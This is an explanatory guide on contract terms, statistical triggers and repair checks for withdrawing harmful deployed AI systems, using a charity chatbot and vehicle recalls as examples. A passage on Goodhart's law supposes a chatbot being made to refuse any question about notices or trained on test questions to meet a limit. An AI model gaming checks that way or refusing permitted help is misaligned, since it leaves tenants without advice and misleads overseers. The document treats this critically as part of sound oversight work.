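The clause below is for the charity's chatbot. The figures are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer would have to fit the wording to the governing law and the rest of the contract.

| Specimen text | Annotation |
|---|---|
| **1. Harm.** "Harmful Behaviour" means output that gives a user a wrong legal deadline or would lead a reasonable user to miss one. It counts even if the Service is available, secure and consistent with its documentation. | The first sentence covers both "thirty days" and "no hurry". The second closes the gap in ordinary agreements. |
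| **2. Trigger.** The Customer may test the live Service at any time by the method in Schedule 1. The Trigger occurs when Harmful Behaviour exceeds the level in Schedule 1. Either party may ask the Independent Tester to repeat the test within five working days. The repeated result binds both parties. | The schedule holds the statistical threshold and names the tester. The parties should agree on both before signing. |
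| **3. Interim measures.** On giving notice of the Trigger, the Customer may restrict or suspend the Service until it passes the Schedule 1 test. The Customer owes no fees for a restricted or suspended function unless the Independent Tester finds that the Trigger did not occur. | The charity can protect tenants before anyone settles the dispute. It risks only the fees if it was wrong. |
| **4. Repair.** The Supplier has 15 working days from notice to repair the Service and must describe each change in writing. A repair fails if the Service does not pass the Schedule 1 test in that time, or if the Trigger occurs again within 90 days of the Service's return to use. | The charity's first repair worked for three weeks, so a single test on delivery would have passed it. |
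| **5. Termination.** After two failed repairs, the Customer may end all or part of this agreement by written notice. One failed repair is enough if Harmful Behaviour has contributed to a user's loss of a home. Repairs count together even if they address different causes. | The lower limit for severe harm follows the lemon-law approach. The last sentence stops a new technical explanation from restarting the count. |
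| **6. Records.** The Supplier must keep inputs, outputs, version numbers and settings for two years and give the Customer access within two working days of a request. | The charity needs these to find tenants who received wrong advice. Data protection law may require a shorter period. |
| **7. Transition.** For 90 days after notice of termination, the Supplier must export the Customer's data in an open format and help it move to a replacement. | The charity can receive this help while the chatbot stays off. |
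| **8. Costs.** On termination under clause 5, the Supplier must refund prepaid fees for any period of suspension and for the remaining term. It must also pay the Customer's reasonable costs of testing, replacement and contacting affected users, up to half the annual fee. It need not pay costs that the Customer caused by changing the Service or ignoring its instructions. | GSA's 25% cap might not pay for many telephone calls on a small contract. The cap here does not apply to the refund or to tenants' own claims. |

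A supplier can restrict topics, change its filters or return to an earlier version without touching the underlying model. If none of these works, the supplier cannot repair the service, and the customer should be free to leave. Suppliers will object that they do not control the model. BSA made a similar point to GSA, arguing that firms delivering an LLM service they did not build would probably be unable to comply. This is a serious objection to a promise that the model will never err, but the specimen requires less than that. A supplier could reasonably ask for a lower cap on costs where the model's developer caused the fault.

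A supplier may also fear that a customer who regrets the purchase will use the trigger to get out of the contract. The charity chooses when to test, and could keep testing until it got a bad result by chance. The independent tester partly addresses this concern, because the supplier can demand a fresh test and recover the suspended fees if the system passes. The supplier could also ask for a limit on the number of tests per month, and that whichever party was wrong pay for the repeated test.

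The number of repairs to allow is likely to be the hardest term to agree on. Some faults have several causes, and a competent engineer may need three attempts to find them all. The contract can let the customer grant a further attempt in writing while the chatbot stays suspended. Tenants are then not exposed to the chatbot during the attempt, and the supplier has a reason to admit when a repair is hopeless, because it loses revenue for as long as the suspension lasts.

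A small customer will find price the hardest objection to answer. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, complained that even GSA's revised draft departed from common commercial practice, and a supplier that objects to such terms from the federal government can refuse them to a charity. The supplier may also charge more to cover the risk. A charity that can't get the whole clause should try to keep three rights that cost the supplier little if its repairs work: to suspend without paying, to see the logs and to leave after two failed repairs.

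## Setting a measurable trigger

The specimen clause leaves the level of harm and the method of testing to a schedule. An organisation needs to specify both in its own policy, even if it has no supplier to bind. They are the main parts of a *trigger*, a condition that the organisation fixes in advance and that requires a named person or body to act once it occurs.

A trigger is stronger than an alert, which only starts an inquiry. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* adapts an international standard on consumer product recalls and distinguishes alerts from triggers. Complaints, performance anomalies, ethical breaches and regulators' inquiries start an assessment, and a preset threshold then helps determine whether to recall the system. Tartaro also wants organisations to name the people who can order a recall. But the guidance gives no figures, so the housing charity could follow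 it and still argue about whether nine dangerous answers a week are too many.

### Naming the harm and counting it

The definition of harm should name an injury and the person who suffers it, as the specimen clause does. "Inaccurate output" names neither, and would include a chatbot's mistake about the charity's opening hours. For the hiring tool, the harm might be rejecting an applicant who has been off work through illness when the tool would have passed a comparable applicant with no absence.

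The organisation next chooses the denominator, the total by which it divides the number of harmful cases. Suppose reviewers find nine seriously wrong answers in 2,000 conversations, a rate of 0.45%. If all nine were among the 300 conversations about eviction notices, the rate for the tenants at risk is 3%.

Dividing by all conversations is easier because nobody has to sort them first, but unrelated traffic can dilute the rate. If the charity lets the chatbot answer questions about parking permits and its traffic doubles, the rate per conversation halves even though the same nine tenants get bad advice. Where one tenant may ask the same question five times, counting tenants is better than counting conversations.

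Reviewers then need grades of severity, which the OECD's four factors for ranking harms can help define. The charity might call an error serious if it could make someone lose a home or a legal right, moderate if the tenant loses time or money that they can recover, and minor if it is only confusing. Each grade should have its own limit, because in a single weighted score a fall in minor errors can hide a rise in serious ones.

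Two people should grade some of the same conversations without seeing each other's marks. If they often disagree, the definitions need more work before anyone sets a limit based on them.

### What each source of evidence misses

| Evidence | Main use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled review, in which staff read a random selection of cases | Estimating how common a harm is | Very rare harms, and errors that reviewers can't recognise |
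| Complaints | Finding harms that nobody thought to look for | People who don't know that the system harmed them, or who lack the time or confidence to complain |
| Incident reports | Explaining grave events in detail | Moderate harm that builds up slowly, and events that staff are afraid to report |
| Staff overrides | Early warning from people who know the work | Errors that staff accept without checking, and any use without human review |
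| Outcome data, such as evictions | Confirming that injuries happened | Recent harm, and what would have happened to people the system turned away |

Only the random sample gives a rate that doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Complaints may rise because the system is causing more harm, or just because the complaint form is easier to find. Overrides may fall because the system has improved or because staff have stopped checking it.

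Outcome data seem the most reliable, but they arrive late. Cardholders may report a fraudulent payment weeks after it happened, and the result of a medical prediction can take years to appear. Solozobov (2026) calls this wait the *blind period* in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. Organisations often use proxies during this period, such as a change in the kind of cases coming in or in the scores a model gives them.

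Solozobov tested such proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, changing the data in controlled ways and simulating blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected every change in the kinds of transaction arriving. If the transactions looked the same as before but different ones were fraudulent, the combination did not detect the change.

The charity's chatbot could fail in the same way. If a new law cut the time for answering a notice from fourteen days to ten, tenants would ask the same questions and the chatbot would give the same answers, which would now be wrong. Statistics about the wording would not reveal the problem, but a housing adviser would notice it after reading a few transcripts. A rate trigger should therefore be based mainly on reviews of sampled transcripts by people who know the subject. Complaints and incident reports can catch problems too rare to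 appear in the sample, and outcome data can later show whether the reviewers were grading the right things.

### The level, the window and the person

A limit is easier to defend if it is based on how much harm would occur without the system. If the charity's human advisers give seriously wrong advice in 0.2% of cases, that is a reasonable rate to tolerate from a chatbot doing the same work. The charity should also state the limit as a number of people, because trustees who accepted the percentage may object when they see how many tenants it represents. At 2,000 conversations a week, 0.2% is about four tenants a week, or 200 a year.

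A longer time window contains more cases, but it reveals a sudden failure more slowly because it mixes the new failure with months of good performance. How soon the harm occurs also limits how long the window can be. Tenants have fourteen days to answer a notice, so a quarterly review would find the problem only after many of them had missed the deadline.

The policy should name a person and a deputy to act when the trigger is met, and let them act without the provider's consent. It should state exactly what they must do, in terms an auditor can check, such as "Switch off answers about deadlines within four hours" rather than "Consider appropriate measures". The person should not be the manager whose budget depends on the chatbot's success.

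### Single events, rates and gaps between groups

A trigger based on a single event suits a harm that is severe and easy to trace to the AI system. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) makes the same distinction for experimental drugs. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and dangerous skin reaction, can be enough to assess whether the drug was the cause. But a heart attack in an older patient might have happened anyway, so investigators need to compare heart attack rates in patients who did and did not receive the drug.

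The chatbot's error resembles the skin reaction, because one conversation is enough to prove it. A rejection by the hiring tool is more like the heart attack. Most applicants for any job are rejected, so we can learn almost nothing about the tool from one rejection.

A trigger based on a single event can suspend a good system, because any system with enough users will occasionally be involved in a disaster. If any eviction took the chatbot offline for months, tenants might face longer waits and worse advice. Staff may also hesitate to file a report if they know it will close the service. Limiting the trigger to a short list of events and keeping the initial pause brief reduce both problems.

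A trigger based on a rate above a set limit works better for harms that are less serious or that every system sometimes causes. Apart from dilution, its weakness is that an average can hide a high rate in one group. Four serious errors in 2,000 conversations is a rate of 0.2%, but if all four tenants were among the 80 who wrote in Polish, the rate for that group is 5%.

The trigger for discrimination should be a gap between groups, because each decision may look defensible by itself. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnic groups, but an employer can apply the same arithmetic to people who have been ill.

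Small numbers make that arithmetic unreliable. Suppose the hiring tool passes 50 of 100 applicants with no absence from work and 3 of the 10 who have been ill. The second group's pass rate is 30%, three-fifths of the first group's 50%. But if each of the ten had a 50% chance of passing, three or fewer would pass about 17% of the time. With tens of thousands of applicants, a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant. The trigger therefore needs both a minimum gap and a minimum number of people.

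A provider can also close a gap without helping anyone, by making the tool reject more of the applicants it used to favour. A tool that treats every group equally badly has no gap. The employer should therefore watch the overall rate of wrong rejections as well as the gap.

### Why a weekly limit raises false alarms

Suppose the charity reviews 2,000 conversations every week and tolerates serious errors in 0.2% of them, or four. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly 0.2% will still produce five or more by chance in about 37% of weeks, so a rule to act on any count above four would probably stop an acceptable system within a month.

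The charity could raise the limit to ten. An acceptable chatbot reaches ten in fewer than one week in a hundred, but the charity checks 52 times a year, so the probability of at least one false alarm over a year is about 35%.

Raising the limit again, to twelve, cuts that probability to about 5%, but it also slows detection of a moderate rise. A chatbot that averages nine serious errors a week, more than twice the tolerated number, would take about five weeks on average to reach twelve in a single week. The rule is slow because it counts only the current week's errors.

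### The sequential probability ratio test

The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) keeps that evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s for quality control in factories. Statisticians later applied it to deaths among doctors' patients and found that it could have helped identify the British doctor Harold Shipman as a murderer well before anyone did.

The test compares two explanations of the results. On one, the system's true error rate is the tolerated rate, and on the other it is the unacceptable rate. A running score measures how much better the second explanation fits:

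$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left[x_i\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(n_i-x_i)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $S_t$ is the score, called the log-likelihood ratio, after $t$ weeks;
- $i$ is the number of a week, from 1 to $t$;
- $n_i$ is the number of conversations that staff reviewed in week $i$;
- $x_i$ is the number of those conversations that contained seriously wrong advice;
- $p_0$ is the tolerated rate and $p_1$ is the unacceptable rate;
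- $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

Before starting, the charity also chooses $\alpha$, the risk of a false alarm if the true rate is $p_0$, and $\beta$, the risk of a miss if the true rate is $p_1$. These fix an upper limit $A$ and a lower limit $B$:

$$A=\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\qquad B=\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

If the score reaches $A$, the system has met the trigger. If it falls to $B$, the system passes the test. While the score is between the two, the charity keeps reviewing.

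#### A worked example

The charity tolerates a rate of 0.2% and regards 0.6% as unacceptable. It accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss. The upper limit is then $\ln(0.90/0.01)$, or about 4.50, and the lower limit is $\ln(0.10/0.99)$, or about −2.29.

Each seriously wrong answer adds $\ln 3$, or about 1.0986, to the score. Each of the other conversations subtracts about 0.004016. In a week with nine such answers among 2,000 conversations, the score therefore rises by about 1.89 ($9\times1.0986-1{,}991\times0.004016$).

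| Serious cases each week | Change in score each week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3.62 | The test clears the system in week one |
| 9 | +1.89 | The score goes from 1.89 to 3.78 to 5.67 and meets the trigger in week three |
| 12 | +5.20 | The score meets the trigger in week one |

The score rises in any week with eight or more cases and falls otherwise. The turning point is a rate of about 0.36%, between the two rates the charity chose.

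"Clears" means only that this run of the test is over. The charity should then reset the score to zero and begin another run, because a long good record would otherwise delay the next alarm. Without resets, the score after ten weeks of four cases each would be about −36. If the chatbot then began making twelve serious errors a week, the score would take eight weeks to reach the trigger.

Resetting raises the risk of a false alarm over the year, because the 1% risk applies to each run and an acceptable chatbot would go through about 40 runs in a year. In this example the actual risk is lower than 1%, at about 0.16% per run or roughly 6% over a year, because the charity checks the score only once a week and the score usually passes a limit by some distance. The fixed limit of twelve has a similar yearly risk, but the sequential test detects an average of nine errors a week in about three weeks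 instead of five.

#### A smaller sample

If the charity can review only 200 conversations a week, the limits stay the same but evidence arrives ten times more slowly. At the rate that gave nine cases in 2,000, reviewers will find an average of 0.9 cases a week, and the score will rise by about 0.19 a week, taking about 24 weeks to meet the trigger. At the unacceptable rate, reviewers will find an average of 1.2 cases a week, and the score will meet the trigger in about nine weeks instead of one. Even a system at the tolerated rate will take about seven weeks to be cleared.

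If the chatbot holds 2,000 conversations a week, it gives seriously wrong advice to 27 tenants in three weeks and 216 in 24 weeks.

An organisation can recover most of the lost time by measuring the error rate only over conversations where serious errors can occur. Suppose all the serious errors occur in the 300 conversations about eviction notices. The same limits of four and twelve errors a week become rates of 1.3% and 4% of those conversations. If reviewers read 200 of the 300, they will find about six of the nine errors, and the score will reach the trigger in week four. A small organisation should therefore spend its reviewing time on the kinds of conversation that can cause harm.

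#### What the test assumes

Wald's test treats conversations as independent. If a landlord sends the same confusing notice to forty tenants on one day, the chatbot may make the same mistake forty times, and the score will jump as if each were separate evidence. The charity may still want to act, since forty households are at risk, but the chance of a false alarm is no longer the stated 1%.

Reviewers' mistakes can delay the trigger more than the formula suggests. If they miss a third of the serious errors, they count eight cases a week instead of twelve. Those eight add only about 0.79, so the trigger is reached in week six instead of week one.

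Setting the two error risks means choosing who bears the consequences of uncertainty. In the example, the charity accepts ten times as much risk of missing a dangerous chatbot as of stopping a safe one. That could be right if the chatbot is the only source of advice at night. If advisers were available by telephone, the charity could reverse the figures, accepting a 10% risk of a false alarm and a 1% risk of a miss. The upper limit would fall to about 2.29, and nine cases a week would meet it in week two. The lower limit would also fall, to −4.50, so the system would have to perform well for longer before the test cleared it.

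### Recent research on monitoring deployed AI

Human review is the expensive part of such a test. An AI judge could grade far more conversations than people can, but it makes mistakes too. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) correct for these mistakes by having people label a small part of each batch. They estimate the judge's bias from the difference between the human and AI labels on those cases, then remove it from the result for the larger batch.

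The method compares the lowest plausible value of the system's average error since monitoring began with the highest plausible value of its error under normal conditions. It raises an alarm when the first exceeds the second by more than a preset tolerance. The operator chooses the maximum probability of a false alarm over the entire monitoring period. That limit holds however often anyone checks the results, and even if the judge is inaccurate.

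In tests on image classification, a language model and a telecommunications task, Zhang and colleagues' method detected harmful changes faster and more accurately than methods that used only human labels or no human labels. A charity might gain less because serious errors are rare. A sample of 200 human-labelled cases would include about one, so an estimate of the judge's bias would be very uncertain.

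The method also averages over the whole period since monitoring began, so an old system takes longer to fail the test. If a chatbot's rate is 0.2% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 0.6%, its average takes another 50 weeks to reach 0.4%. An organisation that uses a running average should restart it after every repair.

A new model also needs new baseline data. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, replaced a model with a smaller one. When the new model was calibrated on fresh data, the miss rate averaged 9.9%, just inside the 10% target. With the old model's data, the rate rose to 16.4%. In the study's replays, every harmful change raised an alarm within 5,000 queries, and no harmless change did. If a provider swaps the underlying model without notice, the deployer would not know that its baseline is out of date.

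An alarm is more useful if it points to a cause. *WATCH* (2025) runs a second monitor that tracks only what users send in. If both monitors raise an alarm, the users or their questions have probably changed. If only the main one does, the relationship between questions and correct answers may have changed, as it would after a new housing law.

The speed of detection should be measured separately. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests monitors on mathematical reasoning and on conversations with users. It defines the false alarm rate as the share of safe sequences that the monitor wrongly flags, and detection delay as the average share of an unsafe sequence that passes before a correct alarm. Detection delay leaves out unsafe sequences that the monitor never flags, so a monitor could miss most of them and still appear fast. A buyer should therefore ask for the miss rate as well.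 Such a monitor helps a person override the chatbot within one conversation, but the charity still needs a trigger for the system as a whole.

### Performance limits in banks

Banks have used statistical models in lending and to detect fraud for decades. On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

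The regulators let each bank choose its own performance thresholds rather than setting an error rate. The bank then compares the model's output with what happened later. If the comparison shows "persistent deviations" outside those thresholds, the bank may need to repair the model by adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. The passage doesn't cover what to do if the deviations continue after a redevelopment.

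Regulators also cannot enforce the guidance itself. They will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The guidance covers a bank's credit-scoring model but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a customer chatbot, though the bank should still decide on suitable controls for the chatbot. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI.

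Many banks rely on rules of thumb. A common one uses the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of a model's inputs or scores has moved from a baseline, and treats a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. Solozobov objects that such limits have no theoretical basis or known error rates, so a bank can't tell how often they will raise false alarms. The distribution can also shift without harming anybody.

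The more useful part of the banking approach is what the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A housing adviser who grades transcripts but can't reach anyone with the power to suspend the chatbot has the independence but not the standing.

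### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Clinical trials are closer to the charity's problem, because investigators must decide whether to continue while people are still at risk. Many trials have a *data monitoring committee*, outside experts who see the accumulating results and advise the sponsor, usually a drug company, whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The committee follows a written charter, ideally adopted before the first patient enrols. Its members should have no financial interest in the result.

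The FDA advises committees that it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. It also warns that repeated checks can lead a committee to see harm where there is none, the same problem as with the charity's weekly limit. A committee can recommend measures short of stopping, such as lowering the dose or excluding patients at particular risk, which resemble restricting an AI system. It can also suspend enrolment or treatment until it resolves an uncertainty, if the sponsor agrees.

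That last condition is a weakness, since the committee only recommends and the sponsor decides. Trial sponsors have reasons to listen, including their duties to patients and the need for a regulator's approval later, but the charity's provider may have no such reasons.

Some current versions of these rules are drafts. The FDA still lists its 2024 text on committees, which would replace guidance from 2006, as a draft. A newer draft on trials that change course according to a plan comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The council endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September.

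The FDA's draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is stricter about stopping a trial early because the drug works than because it seems unlikely to work. To stop because the drug works, a sponsor must set limits beforehand that control the risk of a false positive across all checks of the data. If the drug seems unlikely to work, the draft generally recommends limits that the sponsor may depart from, because the decision to stop is usually "not an algorithmic process" and may depend on safety or other results.

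Judgment also has a place when a result crosses a strict limit. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* quotes the older FDA guidance, which describes a trial in which the evidence of benefit has passed the stopping boundary but new safety concerns leave the overall balance unclear. Judgment in that case makes people more cautious about a new product, whereas a manager who waives a trigger to keep a chatbot online is using judgment to be less cautious.

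### Fixed numbers or judgment

The best argument for setting a fixed number in advance is that people who want to keep a system can't easily choose a convenient threshold after it causes harm. A fixed number also lets outsiders check whether the organisation followed its own rule.

A numerical trigger covers only the harms that someone foresaw. A chatbot that stopped misstating deadlines but began encouraging tenants to withhold rent would pass a test for missed deadlines. A precise figure can also give false confidence when the sample is small or the graders disagree. A rate also leaves out benefits. If the alternative to a flawed chatbot is no advice at all, stopping it at 0.6% could leave tenants worse off.

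Judgment can take all this into account, but the people exercising it are often those who bought or built the system. Clinical trials address this by having outsiders judge first and by restricting the sponsor most when it wants to declare success, since that is when it has the most to gain. A deployer or provider is similarly tempted to keep the system running, so the number should restrict only that choice. Once the number is reached, a first step such as suspension should be mandatory, and no manager should be able to waive it. People should still be free to act sooner, in response to a harm that nobody listed or a pattern that one experienced adviser finds alarming.

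This arrangement will sometimes stop a system that was performing acceptably, in about one year in sixteen in the worked example. Such stops are tolerable if the first step is reversible and the fallback works, and the organisation can leave any permanent decision to people who have looked at the evidence. If even a short stop would be dangerous, the charity needs a better fallback more than a higher limit.

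A provider may also try to meet a published limit without reducing the harm it is meant to measure. Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A provider that knows the limit is twelve serious errors could persuade graders to call some of them moderate, or train the chatbot on the test questions. It could also make the chatbot refuse any question that mentions a notice, which would bring the rate of wrong answers to zero but leave tenants with no help.

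The FDA's draft similarly warns that people who know a trial's interim results or the rule for changing the trial may behave differently, and that someone who knows the rule can sometimes work out the results from the change. It suggests sponsors could keep details of the rule in a confidential document, away from the staff who run the trial.

Because the chatbot is a public service, the charity should publish the definition of harm, the limit, the result and the name of the person who must act, so that tenants and trustees can tell whether it has ignored its own limit. It can still keep the test questions and the choice of transcripts from the provider. It should also track refusals and the share of tenants who leave without an answer. Graders should not report to the chatbot's manager, and any change to the definitions should apply only from the next test run.

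## How to decide that a repair has failed

When a system meets its trigger, the provider usually repairs it and reports that the problem is solved. The deployer needs its own way to check that claim, and a week or two without incidents is weak evidence for it.

### Checking a repair step by step

Before the repair, the provider and the deployer should record what the harm is, how often it occurs, what they think causes it, what the repair will change and which result would count as failure. As in the specimen clause, they should state the aim as an effect on people, such as "no tenant misses a deadline because of the chatbot", rather than a change in the software, such as "the chatbot reads the date off the notice".

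Next, someone other than the repairer tests the system on cases the repairer has not seen, because an engineer with forty bad transcripts can nearly always make the chatbot answer those forty correctly. The new cases should vary whatever might matter. For example, a tenant might paste in half a notice, paste in a notice in Polish, or mention the letter only in the third message. Rerunning the old failures is also useful. If the system passes all the old cases but fails many new ones, the repair was probably narrow.

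The tester then looks for new harm by asking the old and new versions the same ordinary questions and comparing the answers. For the chatbot, the tester checks refusals, advice on rent, and answers to tenants who write in other languages. This comparison would reveal whether the chatbot stopped giving wrong deadlines only because it now refuses to discuss notices.

The organisation then tests the repair in live use for a period it fixes in advance. The period has to include the conditions that produce the harm. Where people could be badly hurt, advisers can spend the first weeks approving every answer before the tenant sees it, so the charity can test the system on real questions without exposing anyone to unchecked answers.

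Finally, reviewers count recurrences, using the same definition and grading as before the repair. They can use the sequential test for this if the charity resets the score to zero on the day of the repair.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose reviewers read $n$ conversations after a repair and find no seriously wrong answers. The true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean conversations in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

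$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the charity needs about 3,000 cases without an error. A provider that demonstrates 50 correct answers has shown only that the rate is probably below 6%.

If reviewers do find some harm, the limit rises:

| Harmful cases found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
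|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,750 |

The charity should choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 3,000 cases, finds one error and then keeps reading until the figures look better, it no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

Requiring zero errors also rejects many good repairs. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. Reviewing a larger sample and allowing two or three errors is fairer to the provider but costs more.

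As with the trigger, reviewers have less to read if they sample conversations where the harm can happen. The charity's tolerated level of four serious errors a week is 1.3% of the 300 weekly conversations about eviction notices. A sample of about 225 of these conversations with no serious errors would support a rate below that, and reviewers could read them in eight days. But the first repair lasted three weeks, so it would have passed an eight-day check. A repair therefore has to be checked on enough cases and over a long enough period.

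The rule assumes a random sample of real use, so 3,000 rewordings of one question are closer to one case than to 3,000. It also assumes reviewers catch every error. If they miss a third of them, the charity needs 4,500 clean cases instead of 3,000. Some deployers will never have enough cases. A clinic that uses a tool on 50 patients a year would need 60 years to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, so it has to rely on tests and on knowing the cause of the fault.

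### Four findings

A bad result after a repair can mean several things, and the right response depends on which of them is true.

| Finding | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The repair never fully took effect | Failures occur in copies or settings that lack it | Complete the roll-out and test again |
| It worked only in part | The harm continues through one channel or from a second cause | Keep the system out of the affected uses while the provider works on the rest |
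| It moved the harm | The original measure improves and another gets worse | Count the repair as failed and reconsider the design |
| The cause lies in the purpose or the data | Each repair brings the same harm back in a new form | Stop repairing |

Providers have a reason to prefer the first finding because it is the only one in which the repair itself is not at fault. They should therefore have to prove it with version records.

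### Tesla's Autopilot and the reopening of a recall

Under American road safety law, the federal regulator, NHTSA, can open a *recall query* to investigate the remedy when crashes continue after a recall. It asks the manufacturer for data, tests repaired cars and examines the later crashes. The query may end with no further action or with another recall. Volkswagen, for example, recalled ID.4 cars whose doors opened while the cars were moving. The doors kept opening after dealers had done the repair, so Volkswagen issued a new recall, and NHTSA closed its query.

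Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, steers and controls speed but needs the driver's constant attention. In its original inquiry, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA closed the inquiry on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day.

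NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the remedy. It also records Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it. A car could therefore count as repaired while that part was switched off. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall did not include other updates Tesla had issued that seemed to address the same concerns.

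Twenty crashes among two million cars are weak evidence on their own, because nobody can tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing the miles driven and the rate before the update. NHTSA's test of the cars is more convincing because it examined what the repair was meant to change, which a count of crashes can't do. The remedy was supposed to make drivers pay attention, but the agency could not find a difference between updated and earlier cars in when the sequence of driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

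NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had the remedy by January 2026, so installation was not the main difficulty. That figure includes cars whose owners never opted in to the optional part of the remedy.

NHTSA appears to have published no result from the query by December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it. Tesla has stopped offering Autopilot, but this does not affect cars already sold with it. A deployer can learn from NHTSA's method but should set a deadline, which NHTSA did not have.

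Two other Tesla inquiries did end in 2026. NHTSA closed one into unexpected braking, which covered 695,000 cars. Tesla had released a software update in early 2022, and reports fell from 300 when the inquiry opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). A fall that steep over four years is good evidence that the repair worked, though some owners may have given up reporting. NHTSA also considered the danger to drivers low.

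The other inquiry concerned a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports roughly 100 crashes, mostly at low speed, and no injuries. NHTSA did not need the crashes to stop altogether, because the damage was minor. The same tolerance would be hard to defend for a car that passes a stopped school bus.

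### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on too early. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses, and after the release some drove on because their software determined that they were in the bus's way.

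Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. The company installed a correction on its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall formally recorded that correction and added no new repair, though press accounts sometimes count the two as separate attempts.

The Austin school district had by then documented 19 incidents. Five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district that updates were in place, as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports. Those five show that Waymo reassured the district too early. They do not prove that the software failed, because the roll-out continued until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had the correction yet.

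Later incidents are harder to explain that way. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 incidents by mid-January 2026. The district repeated its request that Waymo stop driving when children use the buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had also asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. Waymo was still driving then on 12 January, when one of its cars passed a bus picking up pupils at 7:55 a.m.

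The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed that incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly, then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

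This was a different fault from the one in the recall. The software correction may have done exactly what Waymo intended, but children faced the same danger because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The repair had covered the software but not the remote assistance it relied on. An engineer could reasonably call this a new problem, but a deployer that counts failures by injury would record a recurrence.

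Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass buses before it decided on the recall. This comparison is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it doesn't show whether the repair worked, because Waymo had reported that its cars would stay stopped.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Comparing incidents before and after a repair is the right test, but the share that came afterwards is a poor measure of whether the repair failed. The fault existed for about two months before the remedy and the period afterwards was much longer, so the rate could have fallen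 even if most incidents came later. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is hidden, so outsiders cannot work out the rate.

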